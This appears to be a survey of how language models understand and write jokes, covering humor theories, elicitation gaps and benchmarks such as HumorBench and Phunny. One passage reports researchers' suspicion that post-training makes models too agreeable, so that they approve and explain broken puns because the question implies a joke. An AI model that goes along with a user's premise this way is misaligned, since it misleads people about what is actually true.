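# Humor generation as a test of what language models understand and of how well their abilities are elicited

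## What a joke requires, and what it means to elicit an ability

Computational humor is the study of programs that recognize, explain or write jokes. The field began to form around 2000, when researchers wrote rules by hand for narrow kinds of pun. Today it deals mostly with large language models, which learn from very large amounts of text to predict how a text continues and can therefore write text themselves.

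Writing a good joke takes knowledge of the world, a grasp of what people believe and want, and a sense of what an audience will find funny, so a language model that writes one seems to have some of each. When a model writes a bad joke, it may lack the ability, or the test may have failed to elicit it. To tell which, we need an account of what a joke is and of what it means to elicit an ability.

### Two readings of one situation

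Krikmann (2006), in *Contemporary Linguistic Theories of Humour*, describes three long-standing families of humor theory. Superiority theories trace laughter to looking down on someone. Release theories, of which Freud's is the best known, trace it to the discharge of impulses that society forbids. Incongruity theories concern the joke itself, which they describe as containing two incompatible lines of thought. Computational work relies almost entirely on incongruity theories. *Who's Laughing Now?* (Loakman, Thorne and Lin, 2025) explains that the other two families describe the experience of humor and are hard to turn into anything a program could use.

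The idea usually takes the form of incongruity and resolution, in which a joke sets up one reading of a situation, then makes a clashing second reading fit. The standard example comes from the linguist Victor Raskin's *Semantic Mechanisms of Humor* (1985). A patient with a bronchial complaint comes to a doctor's house and asks in a whisper whether the doctor is at home. The doctor's young and pretty wife whispers back that he isn't, and tells the patient to come right in.

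A listener first assumes a medical visit, and that reading works until the last few words, because a patient has no reason to enter the house when the doctor is out. So the listener looks for another reading and finds a lover arriving while the husband is away. The whisper, first taken as a symptom, now seems discreet, and the doctor's absence becomes the reason to go in.

Raskin put this in terms of scripts. A script is the stock knowledge that a word or situation calls up, such as the illness, the consulting room and the examination for a visit to the doctor. On his account, a text carries a joke if it is compatible, fully or in part, with two different scripts and those scripts are opposed. The whisper fits both scripts, and the invitation triggers the switch from one to the other. Raskin required the scripts to be opposites only for the purposes of the text, so doctor and lover qualify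 here even though they are not ordinarily opposites.

The incongruity-resolution theory is less exact than it looks. Ritchie (1999), in *Developing the Incongruity-Resolution Theory*, tried to turn it into something a computer could run and found no precise statement of it. He distinguished two versions that most writers treat as one. In "surprise disambiguation", the set-up has an obvious meaning and a hidden one, and the punchline conflicts with the obvious meaning but fits the hidden one. Ritchie regards Raskin's theory as essentially this version. In the psychologist Jerry Suls's two-stage model, the set-up need not be ambiguous. The punchline seems not to fit, and the listener then finds some rule by which it follows. In one of Suls's examples, a robbery defendant hears that the jury has acquitted him and asks if he can keep the money. No word in the joke changes its meaning, and the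 listener only has to work out that the defendant must have the money.

Ritchie also collected cases in which scholars disagreed about where the incongruity lay. In one children's riddle, a cookie cries because its mother has been "a wafer" so long. One analyst heard "a wafer" first and "away for" second, while others reported that most people hear them in the opposite order. Another pair counted three separate incongruities, including the idea that a cookie has a mother. If experts cannot agree on the incongruity in a children's riddle, the theory is not yet precise enough to use as a method for writing jokes.

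### What the listener has to supply

Raskin tried to work through the doctor's-wife joke mechanically. As Krikmann retells it, he combined the dictionary senses of every word by rule and derived a stiff paraphrase of the patient's question, in which someone who has had treatment for an illness wants to know whether the physician who owns the house is physically in it. He did the same for the reply and for everything the two sentences imply. This led him to ask why the wife wants the patient to come in. The rules could supply one answer, which was that she doesn't realize the patient won't find the doctor there.

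That answer is coherent, but it leaves no joke. The rules don't lead from there to the lover. The listener makes that step by trial and error, using what Raskin called world information, in this case that people having an affair keep their voices down and prefer the husband to be out. None of this is in the text. *Frame-Shifting Humor in Simulation-Based Language Understanding* (Bergen and Coulson, 2006) has a purer example, a sentence about people who enjoyed diving from a tree into the swimming pool so much that the owners decided to put in a little water. The wording is normal, so only someone who pictures the scene and knows what happens to a person who dives into an empty pool will notice anything wrong.

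Besides world knowledge, the listener also needs theory of mind, the ability to work out what others believe, want and intend, including when they are mistaken. The wife may not have understood the patient, or she may want him to herself, and the listener has to prefer the explanation that makes her invitation sensible from her point of view. On one possible reading, she mistakes his hoarse whisper for an amorous one, while he still thinks he has come about his chest.

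Someone who writes the joke or decides to tell it has to guess that the listener will think of medicine first, won't anticipate the lover, and will recognize the stock figure of the unfaithful wife and still enjoy her. Winters (2021), in *Computers Learning Humor Is No Joke*, describes part of this as judging difficulty, since the listener must be able to resolve the incongruity, but not trivially. The teller also has to judge the listener's taste. Raskin's joke comes from an American collection of the 1930s, and someone hearing it now may follow every step and find the wife merely a tired stereotype. Predicting how a given group of listeners will react is called audience modeling.

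### The parts of a joke, and when two jokes are the same

In 1991 Raskin and Salvatore Attardo, who wrote his doctoral thesis under Raskin, extended the script theory into the General Theory of Verbal Humor. It describes a joke by six "knowledge resources", meaning six kinds of choice that together fix the text. The doctor's-wife joke breaks down roughly like this:

| Knowledge resource | What it covers | In the doctor's-wife joke |
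|---|---|---|
| Script opposition | The two clashing scripts | Seeing a doctor, meeting a lover |
| Logical mechanism | The loose logic that lets the second script pass | A whisper suits both illness and secrecy |
| Situation | The other people, objects and actions | A house, a hoarse patient, an absent husband |
| Target | The butt of the joke | The wife, or arguably the husband |
| Narrative strategy | The genre or format | A short exchange of question and answer |
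| Language | The exact wording and the placing of the punchline | The invitation comes last |

Attardo and Raskin ranked six features of a joke by how much changing each one should affect similarity. Two jokes that differ only in language should seem nearly identical, and two that differ in script opposition should seem least alike. The psychologist Willibald Ruch tested the ranking by asking 534 people to rate the similarity of pairs of jokes on a five-point scale. He used three families of seven jokes each, about light bulbs, blondes, and the chicken crossing the road. According to Krikmann, the lower half of the ranking came out as predicted: changes of language mattered least, then narrative strategy, then target. The results for the upper half contradicted the predicted order. Changing the situation made jokes seem at least as different as changing the script opposition, and changing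 the logical mechanism mattered less than either. Ruch's team considered dropping the logical mechanism as an artefact of the theory. Krikmann suspects that people were only judging whether they had heard two versions of the same joke.

That suspicion bears on any claim that a model has written a *new* joke. If a model replaced the doctor with a dentist and reworded the lines, most people would still call it the old joke. Attardo and Raskin were also clear that they had built a tool for analyzing jokes, not a model of how people make them up.

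### Why a clash that fits is still not enough

Many things, such as detective stories and confusing road signs, set up one reading and then replace it without being funny. *The seemingly appropriate but virtually inappropriate. Notes on characteristics of jokes* proposes that a joke also needs an inadequate resolution, one that appears to work only because a character neglects something everybody else would take for granted. This fits the joke about the doctor's wife fairly well if she is the one who misunderstands, because she overlooks the obvious reason a bronchial patient at a doctor's door would whisper.

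Benign violation theory addresses the gap by looking at how people feel about a situation. In *Benign Violations*, McGraw and Warren (2010) propose that people are amused when a situation seems to them both a violation of how things ought to be and, at the same moment, harmless or acceptable. A violation can seem benign because another norm permits it, because the listener cares little about the norm it breaks, or because the situation feels remote. Adultery in the doctor's house breaks a norm, but the characters in the joke are too thinly drawn for anyone to get hurt.

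In one experiment, McGraw and Warren gave 73 people on a campus a short scenario in which a son either buries or snorts his father's ashes, while an assistant watched their faces. Among those who saw the son's act as both wrong and not wrong, 44% smiled or laughed, compared with 13% of those who saw it only one way. In another experiment, people read about a church raffling off a Hummer to its members. Churchgoers and others were about equally disgusted (65% and 69%), but 62% of churchgoers were amused, compared with 92% of the others. Only 39 people read the church version, so the size of that difference is a rough estimate. Comprehension is still unlikely to explain it, because both groups read the same text and presumably understood it equally well but cared about different things.

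### Understanding, predicting and writing

Work on humor in language models mixes three tasks that are best treated separately: understanding a joke, predicting who will like it, and writing a new one.

Understanding a joke means finding the second reading and seeing why it fits. In a 2025 interview, Geoffrey Hinton, one of the founders of modern neural networks, said of an early Google model that explained jokes, "if it can say why a joke's funny, it really does understand". Loakman and colleagues, who quote him, add that a program can sort jokes from non-jokes by a statistical fluke but will hardly ever produce a coherent explanation by accident. Many joke-understanding benchmarks rely on this argument. It is weaker for famous jokes because their explanations may also be in print, as with the joke about the doctor's wife, which dozens of books explain.

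A model could pass every such test and still not know whom a joke will please. Humor researchers have long treated understanding a joke and enjoying it as separate; Dionigi and Cioni (2023), who had 238 Italian adults rate 20 jokes, call comprehension and appreciation the two basic domains of the subject. Someone could explain the raffle story perfectly and wrongly expect churchgoers and non-churchgoers to enjoy it equally, because the explanation includes nothing about how attached a reader is to churches.

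Prediction does not yield new jokes either. A person with faultless taste can pick the best of a thousand jokes, but somebody has to write them first. A writer has to find two scripts that nobody has put together before, a detail that belongs to both, and an order of telling that hides the second script until the end. Most pairs of scripts don't make a joke. Loakman and colleagues see a further obstacle in how language models learn. Training adjusts a model to give the highest possible probability to the words that come next in its training texts, while a punchline works because the listener did not expect it. This conflict is real but probably weaker than it sounds, because a model that has read many jokes can learn that an unexpected turn usually follows the set-up. It is harder to work out where that turn should lead.

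A program can also write jokes without understanding them. JAPE, a program from the 1990s, made punning riddles by filling hand-written templates with words from a dictionary, such as one about a green thing that bounces (a spring cabbage). It had no knowledge of children and no grasp of any situation, yet Winters reports that children found its most comprehensible riddles about as funny as published ones. He also notes that people generally find recognizing jokes easier than writing them, but that writing can be easier for a program, because it can stick to one narrow type of joke while a recognizer has to handle every type. JAPE's success is therefore little evidence of understanding, because its developers had built the understanding into the templates.

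Veale argues in *The Parallax View* that a writer of new jokes also needs the other skills. He wants a joke generator to have a sense of humor that mirrors its audience's, so that it can discard its own bad jokes, and he counts this as a use of theory of mind. That seems right for anyone who hopes to be funny reliably and on any subject, but writing an occasional good joke takes less.

### The claim that humor needs general intelligence

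For about twenty years, many researchers held that humor was "AI-complete", which Winters defines as at least as difficult as general intelligence. Attardo made this claim in 2001. In the 2006 collection that included Bergen and Coulson's article, Oliviero Stock and Carlo Strapparava called computational humor AI-complete because good humor takes a subtle understanding of situations. Anton Nijholt wrote in the same collection that general humor understanding would have to wait until researchers had solved all the problems of AI. Stock had described humor in 2002 as "one of the most sophisticated forms of human intelligence". In *Computational research and the case for taking humor seriously*, Cowie (2023) thought two decades of research had supported that judgment.

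Attardo has since retracted his version. In a workshop talk, *How many stochastic parrots does it take to change a lightbulb?* (2025), he called it a guess, "not a terrible one", that had taken almost thirty years to be proven wrong. His reason was that systems which plainly lack general intelligence now handle significant aspects of recognizing and generating humor. This is compatible with Winters (2021), who kept the label for a program that could handle *all* types of humor. We can no longer infer that a program has human-level intelligence because it wrote a decent joke. Attardo's retraction leaves open whether a program could be consistently funny, for any audience and in any situation, without something close to general intelligence.

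### Ability and elicitation

Whether a model can write a good joke depends on which model it is and how it is asked. A base model is a language model trained only to predict text. Given the top of a page of jokes, it will continue with the sort of text such pages contain, good or bad. Post-training, often on human preferences, then turns the base model into an assistant that answers requests. Most people only use models after post-training, and Veale blames one part of it, the training that makes models helpful and polite, for punchlines he finds anodyne and bland. This is an observation, which he did not measure. If he is right, a test of an assistant's jokes partly measures how polite it was trained to be.

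Elicitation means getting a model to show an ability it already has, through prompting, sampling, selection or training. Prompting is choosing what to ask and how. Sampling is generating several outputs, which can differ because a model's word choice is partly random. Selection is keeping the best of them. Training is adjusting the model further. Whether it counts as elicitation is doubtful, because it can teach a new ability as well as bring out an existing one.

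The elicitation gap is the difference between what a test drew out of a model and the best that model could have done. Write Q(e) for the quality of a model's jokes under a method of elicitation e. The gap for a test that used method e is then

max Q(e′) − Q(e),

where the maximum runs over every method e′ that might have been tried. Nobody can try them all, so nobody knows the first term. A test result therefore sets a floor under the model's ability, and a better method can raise the floor later.

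Figures that Veale reports from his own earlier work show how much results can depend on the method. When he used a simple filter on the length of set-up and punchline, a human judge rated 19.3% of a model's surviving outputs as new and at least moderately funny. The share was about one in ten for a model he had trained further on jokes from Reddit, and about one in fifteen with chain-of-thought prompting, which has the model reason in writing before it answers. Someone who tried only chain-of-thought prompting would therefore have reported about a third of the success rate found with the filter. The exact numbers are uncertain because they rest on a single judge and a low bar, but the ordering is a useful warning that more elaborate methods can do worse.

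### Why a good joke tells more than a bad one

One success is stronger evidence about a model's ability than one failure. Suppose, for illustration, that a capable model writes a good joke once in 20 attempts and a rater recognizes a good joke half the time, so each attempt succeeds with probability 0.025. Suppose also that an incapable model succeeds by luck or copying once in 1,000 attempts. A success is then 25 times as likely from the capable model, and an observer who started at 50% confidence that the model has the ability should move to 96%. A failure has a probability of 0.975 from the capable model and 0.999 from the incapable one, so it should lower the observer's confidence only from 50% to a little over 49%.

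The asymmetry rests on two assumptions, and either can fail. The first is that the joke is new. In Veale's length-filtered sample, a further 11.3% of the outputs were existing jokes that the model had remembered or lightly reworked. A model that repeats the joke about the doctor's wife, or changes the doctor to a dentist, has shown only that it has read about humor. The second assumption is that the rater rarely approves a bad joke. If the rater in the example wrongly approves 2% of bad jokes, one success becomes only about twice as likely from the capable model as from the incapable one, so it is much weaker evidence of ability. A joke that several people independently find funny, and that nobody can trace to a source, is much stronger evidence than a high score from one lenient judge.

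A bad joke has several possible causes. Suppose someone asks an assistant for a joke about a doctor and gets a weak pun about patience. The model may be unable to find a second script that fits. The prompt may have asked for something suitable for the office, which ruled out a script about a lover. The sixth attempt might have been good, but the tester looked only at the first. Or the joke may have been fine, but the rater has heard too many about doctors. An experimenter can separate these causes only by changing one while holding the others fixed. Even after a hundred more failures with the same prompt and the same rater, most of them would remain possible.

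## Tests of whether models understand jokes

Tests of understanding are easier to interpret than tests of joke writing, because most questions about an existing joke have a right answer. A tester can ask whether a text is a joke, which caption belongs to a drawing, why a line is funny, or what would spoil it. In each format, a model can score well without understanding the joke, and much of the research since 2022 has examined how often this happens.

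### Telling jokes from other text

In the simplest tests, the model reads a short text and labels it, for example as "pun" or "not a pun". Its score is the share of labels it gets right, or a similar measure. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Computational Humor with Multimodal LLMs*, a survey of tests that involve images, warn that a model can predict such labels from recurring surface patterns and still be unable to explain the joke.

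*Decoders Laugh as Loud as Encoders* (Borodach, Dandekar and colleagues, 2025) had models sort texts into five types of joke and a sixth class of non-jokes, assuming that a model that sorts them well understands them. After training on examples, OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 0.85 out of 1, and RoBERTa, a far smaller model from 2019, scored 0.86. RoBERTa is unlikely to understand jokes as well as GPT-4o does, so the test may not measure understanding. All the dark jokes came from one website, and the ironic jokes and the wordplay came from sites of their own, so a model could have done well by learning each site's style.

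In *Pun Unintended*, Zangari and Marcuzzo (2025) found a similar clue in a standard collection of puns. Many English puns follow stock patterns, as in "Old bankers never die, they just lose interest". In the collection's test portion, 173 texts contained one of six such patterns, and 171 of those were puns. Zangari and Marcuzzo therefore built a new set in which each pattern appears in 100 puns and 100 non-puns. One non-pun is "I used to be a comedian, but my life became chaotic"; the original pun ended with "a joke".

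When GPT-4o called a text a pun, it was right about 98% of the time on the old collection and 80% of the time on the new set. DeepSeek-R1 identified 98% of the real puns in the new set, but only 70% of the texts it called puns were puns, compared with 50% for a program that called everything a pun. The models evidently use the pattern as a clue, though they don't rely on it entirely.

### The New Yorker caption contest

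Every week *The New Yorker* prints a cartoon without a caption. Readers send in captions, editors choose three finalists, and readers vote for the winner. *Do Androids Laugh at Electric Sheep?* (Hessel, Marasović and colleagues, 2022) turned 14 years of these contests into three tasks, and most later work on cartoons builds on them.

In the matching task, the model gets a cartoon and five captions, and has to pick the one that a reader wrote for it. The other four were finalists for other cartoons, so each of the five is a good caption for some cartoon. One cartoon shows absurdly large coffee mugs, and the right caption is "Can you please pass the cow?" A model could answer some items correctly by finding a caption that mentions an object in the drawing, but here it has to connect the cow to the large amount of milk that such large mugs would need.

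In the ranking task, models picked which of two captions for the same cartoon was a finalist or a crowd favorite. Some models saw the drawing, and others read descriptions of it written by people. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| | Matching | Ranking, crowd's choice | Ranking, editors' choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 20.0 | 50.0 | 50.0 |
| Model that sees only the captions | 19.4 | 59.4 | 64.5 |
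| CLIP, a small image model, trained on the task | 62.3 | 57.0 | 66.9 |
| GPT-4, reading descriptions | 84.5 | 73.3 | 68.2 |
| People, seeing the cartoon | 94.0 | 83.7 | 64.6 |

The captions-only model shows whether a task can be done without seeing the drawing. It did no better than chance on the matching task, so the captions alone do not reveal the answer. But it did as well on the editors' choices as people who could see the drawing, so a score in the mid-60s on that task is no evidence that a model has understood a cartoon.

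The human figures come from only three people, two of whom were authors of the study. Unlike them, GPT-4 was given descriptions that noted what was unusual about the scene, so it did not have to find the incongruity itself.

In the explanation task, the model writes a few sentences on why the caption is funny, and crowd workers choose between its explanation and one by a human author. They preferred the human's explanation to GPT-4's in 68% of comparisons. All three judges preferred the human's on 39 of 130 cartoons and GPT-4's on 8. In most of the 39, GPT-4 had misread the picture. In one cartoon, two cave people look out of their hole at a man who has a cave. The caption, "Personally, I'm not a big fan of modern architecture", refers to the cave, but GPT-4 applied it to the hole.

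A model could win some of these comparisons by writing well. Still, judges preferred GPT-4's explanations to those of its predecessor GPT-3 in 93% of comparisons, a larger margin than the human author had over GPT-4.

These results are now old. *Learning to Think Like a Cartoon Captionist* (Vural, Kukul and colleagues, 2026) trained an openly available model on worked examples that follow incongruity and resolution. Each example identifies the odd thing in the drawing, then tests whether each caption makes sense of it. The largest version scored 76.1% on ranking, higher than OpenAI's o3 and the paper's figure for non-expert people, although that human figure must be lower than the 83.7% in the table.

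### Grading explanations against a checklist

In *Which LLMs Get the Joke?*, Narad, Suresh and colleagues (2025) object that ranking captions mixes comprehension with taste, and that a list of options can hint at the punchline. In their benchmark, HumorBench, the model reads a description of a cartoon and its caption, then explains the joke in under 200 words. The score depends on whether the explanation contains the joke's "elements", short statements that any correct explanation has to include. The benchmark has 499 elements for about 300 cartoons. In one cartoon, a politician addresses woodland animals from a podium and says, "As a weasel, I need your vote". An explanation has to mention that "weasel" is an insult used for politicians and that it is also meant literally here.

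GPT-4o grades the explanations as a model judge, a language model that scores answers in place of people. It agreed with human verdicts on 92% of 300 test cases. It passed 14.8% of the explanations that should have failed and failed 6.5% of those that should have passed. Narad and colleagues call the judge lenient and treat the scores as upper bounds.

For strong models that is probably the wrong way round, because a strong model gives the judge many good explanations to fail by mistake and few bad ones to pass. If c is the share of elements that a model really covers, its expected score is

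0.935c + 0.148(1 − c).

A model that covered 90% would score about 86%. The judge's errors raise a score only when c is below about 69%.

A model can get credit on HumorBench by offering several possible readings of a joke, one of which is right, because the judge is instructed not to penalize extra detail. The word limit restricts this somewhat. Every item is also a real joke, so the benchmark doesn't test whether a model can recognize when there is no joke to explain.

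OpenAI's o3 scored highest, at 87.5%, and the next group of models scored around 80%. Most of the top models were reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. DeepSeek-R1 scored 79.8%, against 72.2% for DeepSeek-V3, which has the same architecture but lacks the reasoning training. Claude 3.7 Sonnet rose from 80.4% to 83.6% when it could think briefly before answering, but larger thinking budgets made it worse, and Narad and colleagues could not explain why.

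R1-Zero, a version of the DeepSeek model that learned to reason only on science and mathematics problems, did nearly as well as R1, which had broader training. Microsoft's Phi-4 Reasoning Plus, whose reasoning training covered only mathematics and code, beat the model it was built from. That training presumably taught neither model anything about weasels or politicians. The models probably already had the knowledge and now used it better, for instance by trying a second reading when the first did not fit. If so, the earlier versions' scores understated their knowledge.

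### New puns and broken puns

A model may have been trained on an explanation of any published joke. To try to avoid this, Cocchieri, Ragazzi and colleagues (2025) wrote their own puns for *What do you call a dog that is incontrovertibly true?*. Their benchmark, Phunny, has 350 puns in the same form as the title, whose answer is "dogma". Each answer must be a real word that begins with the subject of the question, but it can't be a related word ("doggy") or a compound ("rainbow" from "rain"). To check for contamination, meaning test items that may have appeared in a model's training data, they searched the web for each pun, used a model to read the top ten results, and dropped the 20 puns that turned up. This is a reasonable filter, though a search can miss pages.

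Phunny has three tasks. In comprehension, the model reads a question and answer, says whether it understands the joke, and explains. Some of the puns are fakes, made by replacing the subject with another word, such as "cat" with "pet" or "bus", so that the answer no longer contains the subject. In resolution, the model reads the question and supplies the answer. In generation, it writes a new pun of the same type, here about a given subject. The table shows the success rates of some of the nine models and of a group of 60 English speakers.

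| | Explains real puns | Rejects fake puns | Supplies the answer | Writes a valid pun |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 78.3 | 4.7 | 93.9 | 93.5 |
| GPT-4o | 64.9 | 16.2 | 79.9 | 85.3 |
| Llama 3.3 (70B) | 70.0 | 29.3 | 67.3 | 25.5 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 44.6 | 40.3 | 69.5 | 80.1 |
| People | 87.9 | 90.9 | 85.7 | 88.7 |

Supplying the joke's answer is much like solving a crossword clue. The model needs a word that starts with "dog" and means something incontrovertibly true, and it can find one without recognizing that the result is meant to be funny. It can also write a "valid" pun without recognizing the humor, because the pun only has to follow the rules. When o3-mini could choose its own subjects, all 50 of its puns were valid, but only 38% of the subjects were distinct.

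The results for fake puns are surprising. Given a pun about a van that draws maps, with the answer "cartographer", o3-mini accepted it and explained it as a play on a double meaning. The original must have been about a car. o3-mini can fill in such puns better than people can, so it can use the wordplay they depend on, yet it failed to detect that the wordplay was missing here. Microsoft's small Phi-3.5 rejected 47.7% of the fake puns and was the only model to reject more than Gemini, but it explained only 14.9% of the real ones, so it was probably just bad at recognizing puns of any kind.

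The prompt may explain part of the failure. The models got five worked examples for the other two tasks but none for comprehension, so they had no indication that the answer had to begin with the subject. A model could have taken the van for a weak joke of a looser kind.

Zangari and Marcuzzo ran a test that is less open to this objection. They took 200 puns and replaced the word that carries the joke. The original of one is "Long fairy tales have a tendency to dragon", where the reader hears "drag on". The replacements were:

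- "wyvern", which is close in meaning to the word on the page
- "prolong", which is close in meaning to the hidden phrase
- "brag gone", which sounds similar and means nothing
- "tick", a random word

None of the new sentences is a pun. Even with a definition of a pun and six worked examples, half of them non-puns, GPT-4o, the best of the seven models, recognized only 59% of the "prolong" type and 33% of the "brag gone" type as non-puns. All seven models were right on at least 80% of random sentences, so they mainly mistake sentences that resemble puns for puns.

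Zangari and Marcuzzo think the models may be repairing the pun as they reason. A person who reads that long fairy tales "brag gone" may well think of "drag on" too, and working out the intended joke is a kind of understanding. The models' mistake is to report that the sentence works as written.

There were signs of this weakness in earlier tests. Jentzsch and Kersting (2023), in *ChatGPT is fun, but it is not funny!*, found that ChatGPT could explain puns that fitted a pattern it had learned, but not other kinds. Xu, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *A good pun is its own reword*, were the first to test large language models systematically on puns, and found that the models recognized puns reasonably well but had more trouble explaining them. The altered puns weaken the argument that nobody explains a joke by accident, because they show that models can produce a fluent explanation for a joke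 that isn't there. A good explanation of a real joke is therefore stronger evidence of understanding when the same model also rejects fake ones.

### Why sound is a special problem

Puns, unlike most other jokes, test whether a language model knows which words sound alike. Before the model processes a text, software cuts it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed list, and turns each token into a number. "Weight" and "wait" become different numbers, and those numbers don't record that the two words sound the same. The model can learn this only indirectly, from rhymes, misspellings, pronunciation guides and existing puns.

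This matters for heterographic puns, which rely on two words that sound alike but are spelled differently, as when somebody buys a boat because it was "for sail". It should matter much less for homographic puns, where one spelling has two meanings, as in the weasel example. The results mostly fit this. On HumorBench, wordplay made up 24% of all elements but only 19% of the hardest ones. That doesn't necessarily contradict the idea that models struggle with puns, because the wordplay that Narad and colleagues show from the hard set relies on words like "suit" and "routine", which have one spelling and can be understood without information about sound.

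Zangari and Marcuzzo had native speakers review 80 wrong answers from each of three models. GPT-4o had paired two words that are not similar enough in sound or spelling to make a pun in 50 of its 80 answers, and DeepSeek-R1 had done so in 27. Zangari and Marcuzzo attribute these errors to tokenization, which is plausible, but they did not test this explanation.

Baluja (2025), in *Text Is Not All You Need*, came closer to testing understanding by giving Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash written puns along with recordings of them made with an ordinary text-to-speech program. GPT-4o then compared Gemini's explanations of the puns with human ones, using notes on the correct double meaning. It judged each pair in both orders because model judges tend to favor whichever answer comes first.

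When Gemini had only the text, its explanation beat the human one for 68.9% of the homographic puns and 47.8% of the heterographic ones. This gap is consistent with missing sound being a handicap. When Gemini also had the recording, the figures rose to 72.6% and 51.7%.

The gains are harder to interpret than the gap. If the recording helped by supplying the missing sound, it should have helped most with heterographic puns, where two spellings share a sound, but homographic puns gained almost as much (3.7 points against 4.0). Baluja also found a small improvement on jokes that were not puns. In his 2024 preprint, the model did worse on heterographic puns with two of the three synthetic voices (44.6% and 45.4%) than with text alone. With the recording but no text, it scored 25.5%.

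Baluja showed that speech can preserve the ambiguity. When a model other than Gemini transcribed a recording of "Patience is a heavy weight", the two spellings it ranked as most likely for the last word were "weight" and "wait". It is unclear whether Gemini used this ambiguity. Receiving the same joke twice may be enough to help, which could be tested by having the model read the text twice.

### Taking the joke out

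A model that cannot write a good joke may still be able to identify which part of one is funny. *Getting Serious about Humor* (Horvitz, Chen and colleagues, 2024) uses material from an online game in which players make as few changes as they can to turn headlines from the satirical newspaper *The Onion* into ones that could pass for real news. For example, a player need only delete "Delicious" from "Scientists Discover Delicious New Species". In the study, the model turns a funny headline into a serious one, and people judge the result.

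Ten students rated 100 headlines from each source, and each headline got three ratings. They took 49% of GPT-4's edited headlines for real news, compared with 33% of those edited by human players. They found 3% of GPT-4's headlines funny, compared with 7% of the players'. GPT-4 did about as well on tweets that mix English and Hindi. It can't have memorized the answers for these, because no edited versions were online. The raters found 48% of the original tweets humorous but only 16% of GPT-4's versions, about the same as for ordinary tweets.

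GPT-4 did much worse in the other direction, turning serious headlines into satire. The students found 10% of its results funny, against 24% for *The Onion*. That comparison is harsh, since *The Onion* prints fewer than 3% of the headlines its writers propose, while GPT-4's attempts weren't filtered this heavily.

Horvitz and colleagues also tried a much cruder method than GPT-4, in which RoBERTa replaced the least probable words in a headline with likelier ones. The students took 30% of its headlines for real and found 5% funny, which is close to the results for the human players. So finding the funny part of a satirical headline may require little more than finding the unexpected word. GPT-4's edits were more convincing and more coherent than RoBERTa's, so it was probably doing more than that, but the test doesn't show how much more. The results therefore don't establish that GPT-4 understands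 where the joke is and merely can't write one.

Judging by the crude method, removing humor is easier than adding it because almost any ordinary word in place of "Delicious" will make the headline serious, while very few unexpected words will suggest that the scientists have been eating their discovery.

### Which failures point to which weakness

Missing knowledge explains only some of these failures. Narad and colleagues collected the 100 elements that models missed most often. On this set, o3 scored 60% and GPT-4o scored 43%. Some of these elements depend on a cultural reference, such as a toy fish that sings "Take Me to the River", but references were no more common among them (18%) than in the benchmark as a whole (19%). Other hard elements need no special knowledge. In one cartoon, a shark with a swimmer standing on its back asks another shark for help with the groceries, and only 40%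 of the models wrote that the swimmer is the groceries.

Every large model knows what sharks eat. The models either failed to connect this with the caption or left it out as too obvious to mention, and a checklist can't distinguish the two. The second explanation is plausible for a cartoon of a man sitting on a giant egg, where the required element is that humans don't lay eggs. A follow-up question would usually show which happened. If the model can immediately say what the groceries are, the test missed something the model knew.

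The gap between the two kinds of pun and the results for word pairs that don't sound alike are both fairly good evidence that sound is a weak point for models. Baluja's recordings add little, because the improvement doesn't appear where it should if missing sound were the problem.

The evidence is strongest for shallow pattern matching. The native speakers examined 80 of GPT-4o's wrong answers. In 66 of them, the model gave a reading that the sentence did not support, and only 9 involved a wrong meaning for a word. So GPT-4o usually identified the words' meanings correctly but not whether the context allowed both meanings, which a pun requires.

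The models may have been able to check whether the puns worked, even though they didn't. Zangari and Marcuzzo suspect that post-training had made them too agreeable, so that they looked for a pun because the question suggested one. The models in all these pun tests also date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better. Researchers could show the older models several broken puns, explain why each fails, and then repeat the test, which Zangari and Marcuzzo leave to future work. If the models then rejected most of the fakes, their original scores would have reflected a habit of going along with the question more than a lack of understanding.

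## Jokes and theory of mind

A reader can tell that a pun doesn't work without considering anyone's beliefs, but some other jokes depend entirely on what someone believes. In one wordless cartoon, a patient lies on a couch describing his troubles while the therapist does something else. To get the joke, the viewer has to realize that the patient thinks the therapist is listening. A model that understands or invents jokes like this may be showing theory of mind.

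### Minds inside the joke and outside it

Mental states can matter to a joke in two places. One is inside the joke, where a character may have a false belief, as the patient does, or a speaker may be ironic. Someone who says "lovely weather" in a downpour doesn't believe it and wants the listener to notice, whereas a liar wants to be believed. To tell irony from a lie, the listener has to work out what the speaker wants people to think.

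The teller of a joke has to guess what the listener knows and expects. A later section deals with which jokes a particular group will prefer.

A joke can require judging what the audience will think without requiring anyone to follow a character's beliefs. A drawing of a flower that resembles a brain on its spinal cord has no characters, but the cartoonist still had to judge that viewers would recognize both the flower and the brain. A good pun is therefore no evidence that a model can follow a character's beliefs. It is also only weak evidence that the model considered its listener, because a stock format such as the riddle creates the right expectations in the listener by itself.

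### What studies of people show

Some theorists have claimed that all humor requires theory of mind. The psychologist Andrea Samson, who used the therapist and flower cartoons in her experiments, tested this in *The influence of empathizing and systemizing on humor processing* (2012). She showed 33 adults 60 wordless cartoons of three types:

- visual puns, which depend on a resemblance, like the flower
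- semantic cartoons, which depend on a clash of meanings, such as a passenger on an airplane with crash-test dummies
- theory-of-mind cartoons, in which one character doesn't know what another is thinking or doing

The participants said they understood about 91% of the cartoons, with no significant difference between the types. They then explained five of each type aloud, and on average got 4.0 of the visual puns right, 3.8 of the semantic cartoons and 2.2 of the theory-of-mind cartoons.

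An explanation of a theory-of-mind cartoon counted as correct only if it mentioned the false belief. Samson concludes that people sometimes found a different aspect of the cartoon funny. Some may also have thought the belief too obvious to mention, like the shark's groceries in HumorBench. So a person can enjoy one of these cartoons without mentioning the false belief, and perhaps without noticing it.

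Studies of autistic people, who often find it hard to infer what others think, give a clearer test. *Stimulus Characteristics Affect Humor Processing in Individuals with Asperger Syndrome* (Samson and Hegenloh, 2010) compared people with Asperger syndrome, then a separate diagnosis on the autism spectrum, with a control group. The two groups enjoyed visual puns equally. The Asperger group had more trouble understanding and enjoying cartoons that depend on theory of mind, and referred to mental states less often when explaining the cartoons.

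Two other studies together give good evidence against the claim that all humor requires theory of mind. In a study by Weiss and colleagues that Samson (2013) describes in *Humor(lessness) elucidated*, 24 boys with Asperger syndrome and 24 without it watched slapstick scenes from *Ice Age* and *Madagascar*, and the two groups found them about equally funny. Samson had also scanned people's brains for her dissertation, *Cognitive and Neural Humor Processing* (2008). Areas associated with thinking about other minds responded to theory-of-mind cartoons, responded less to semantic ones, and did not respond to visual puns.

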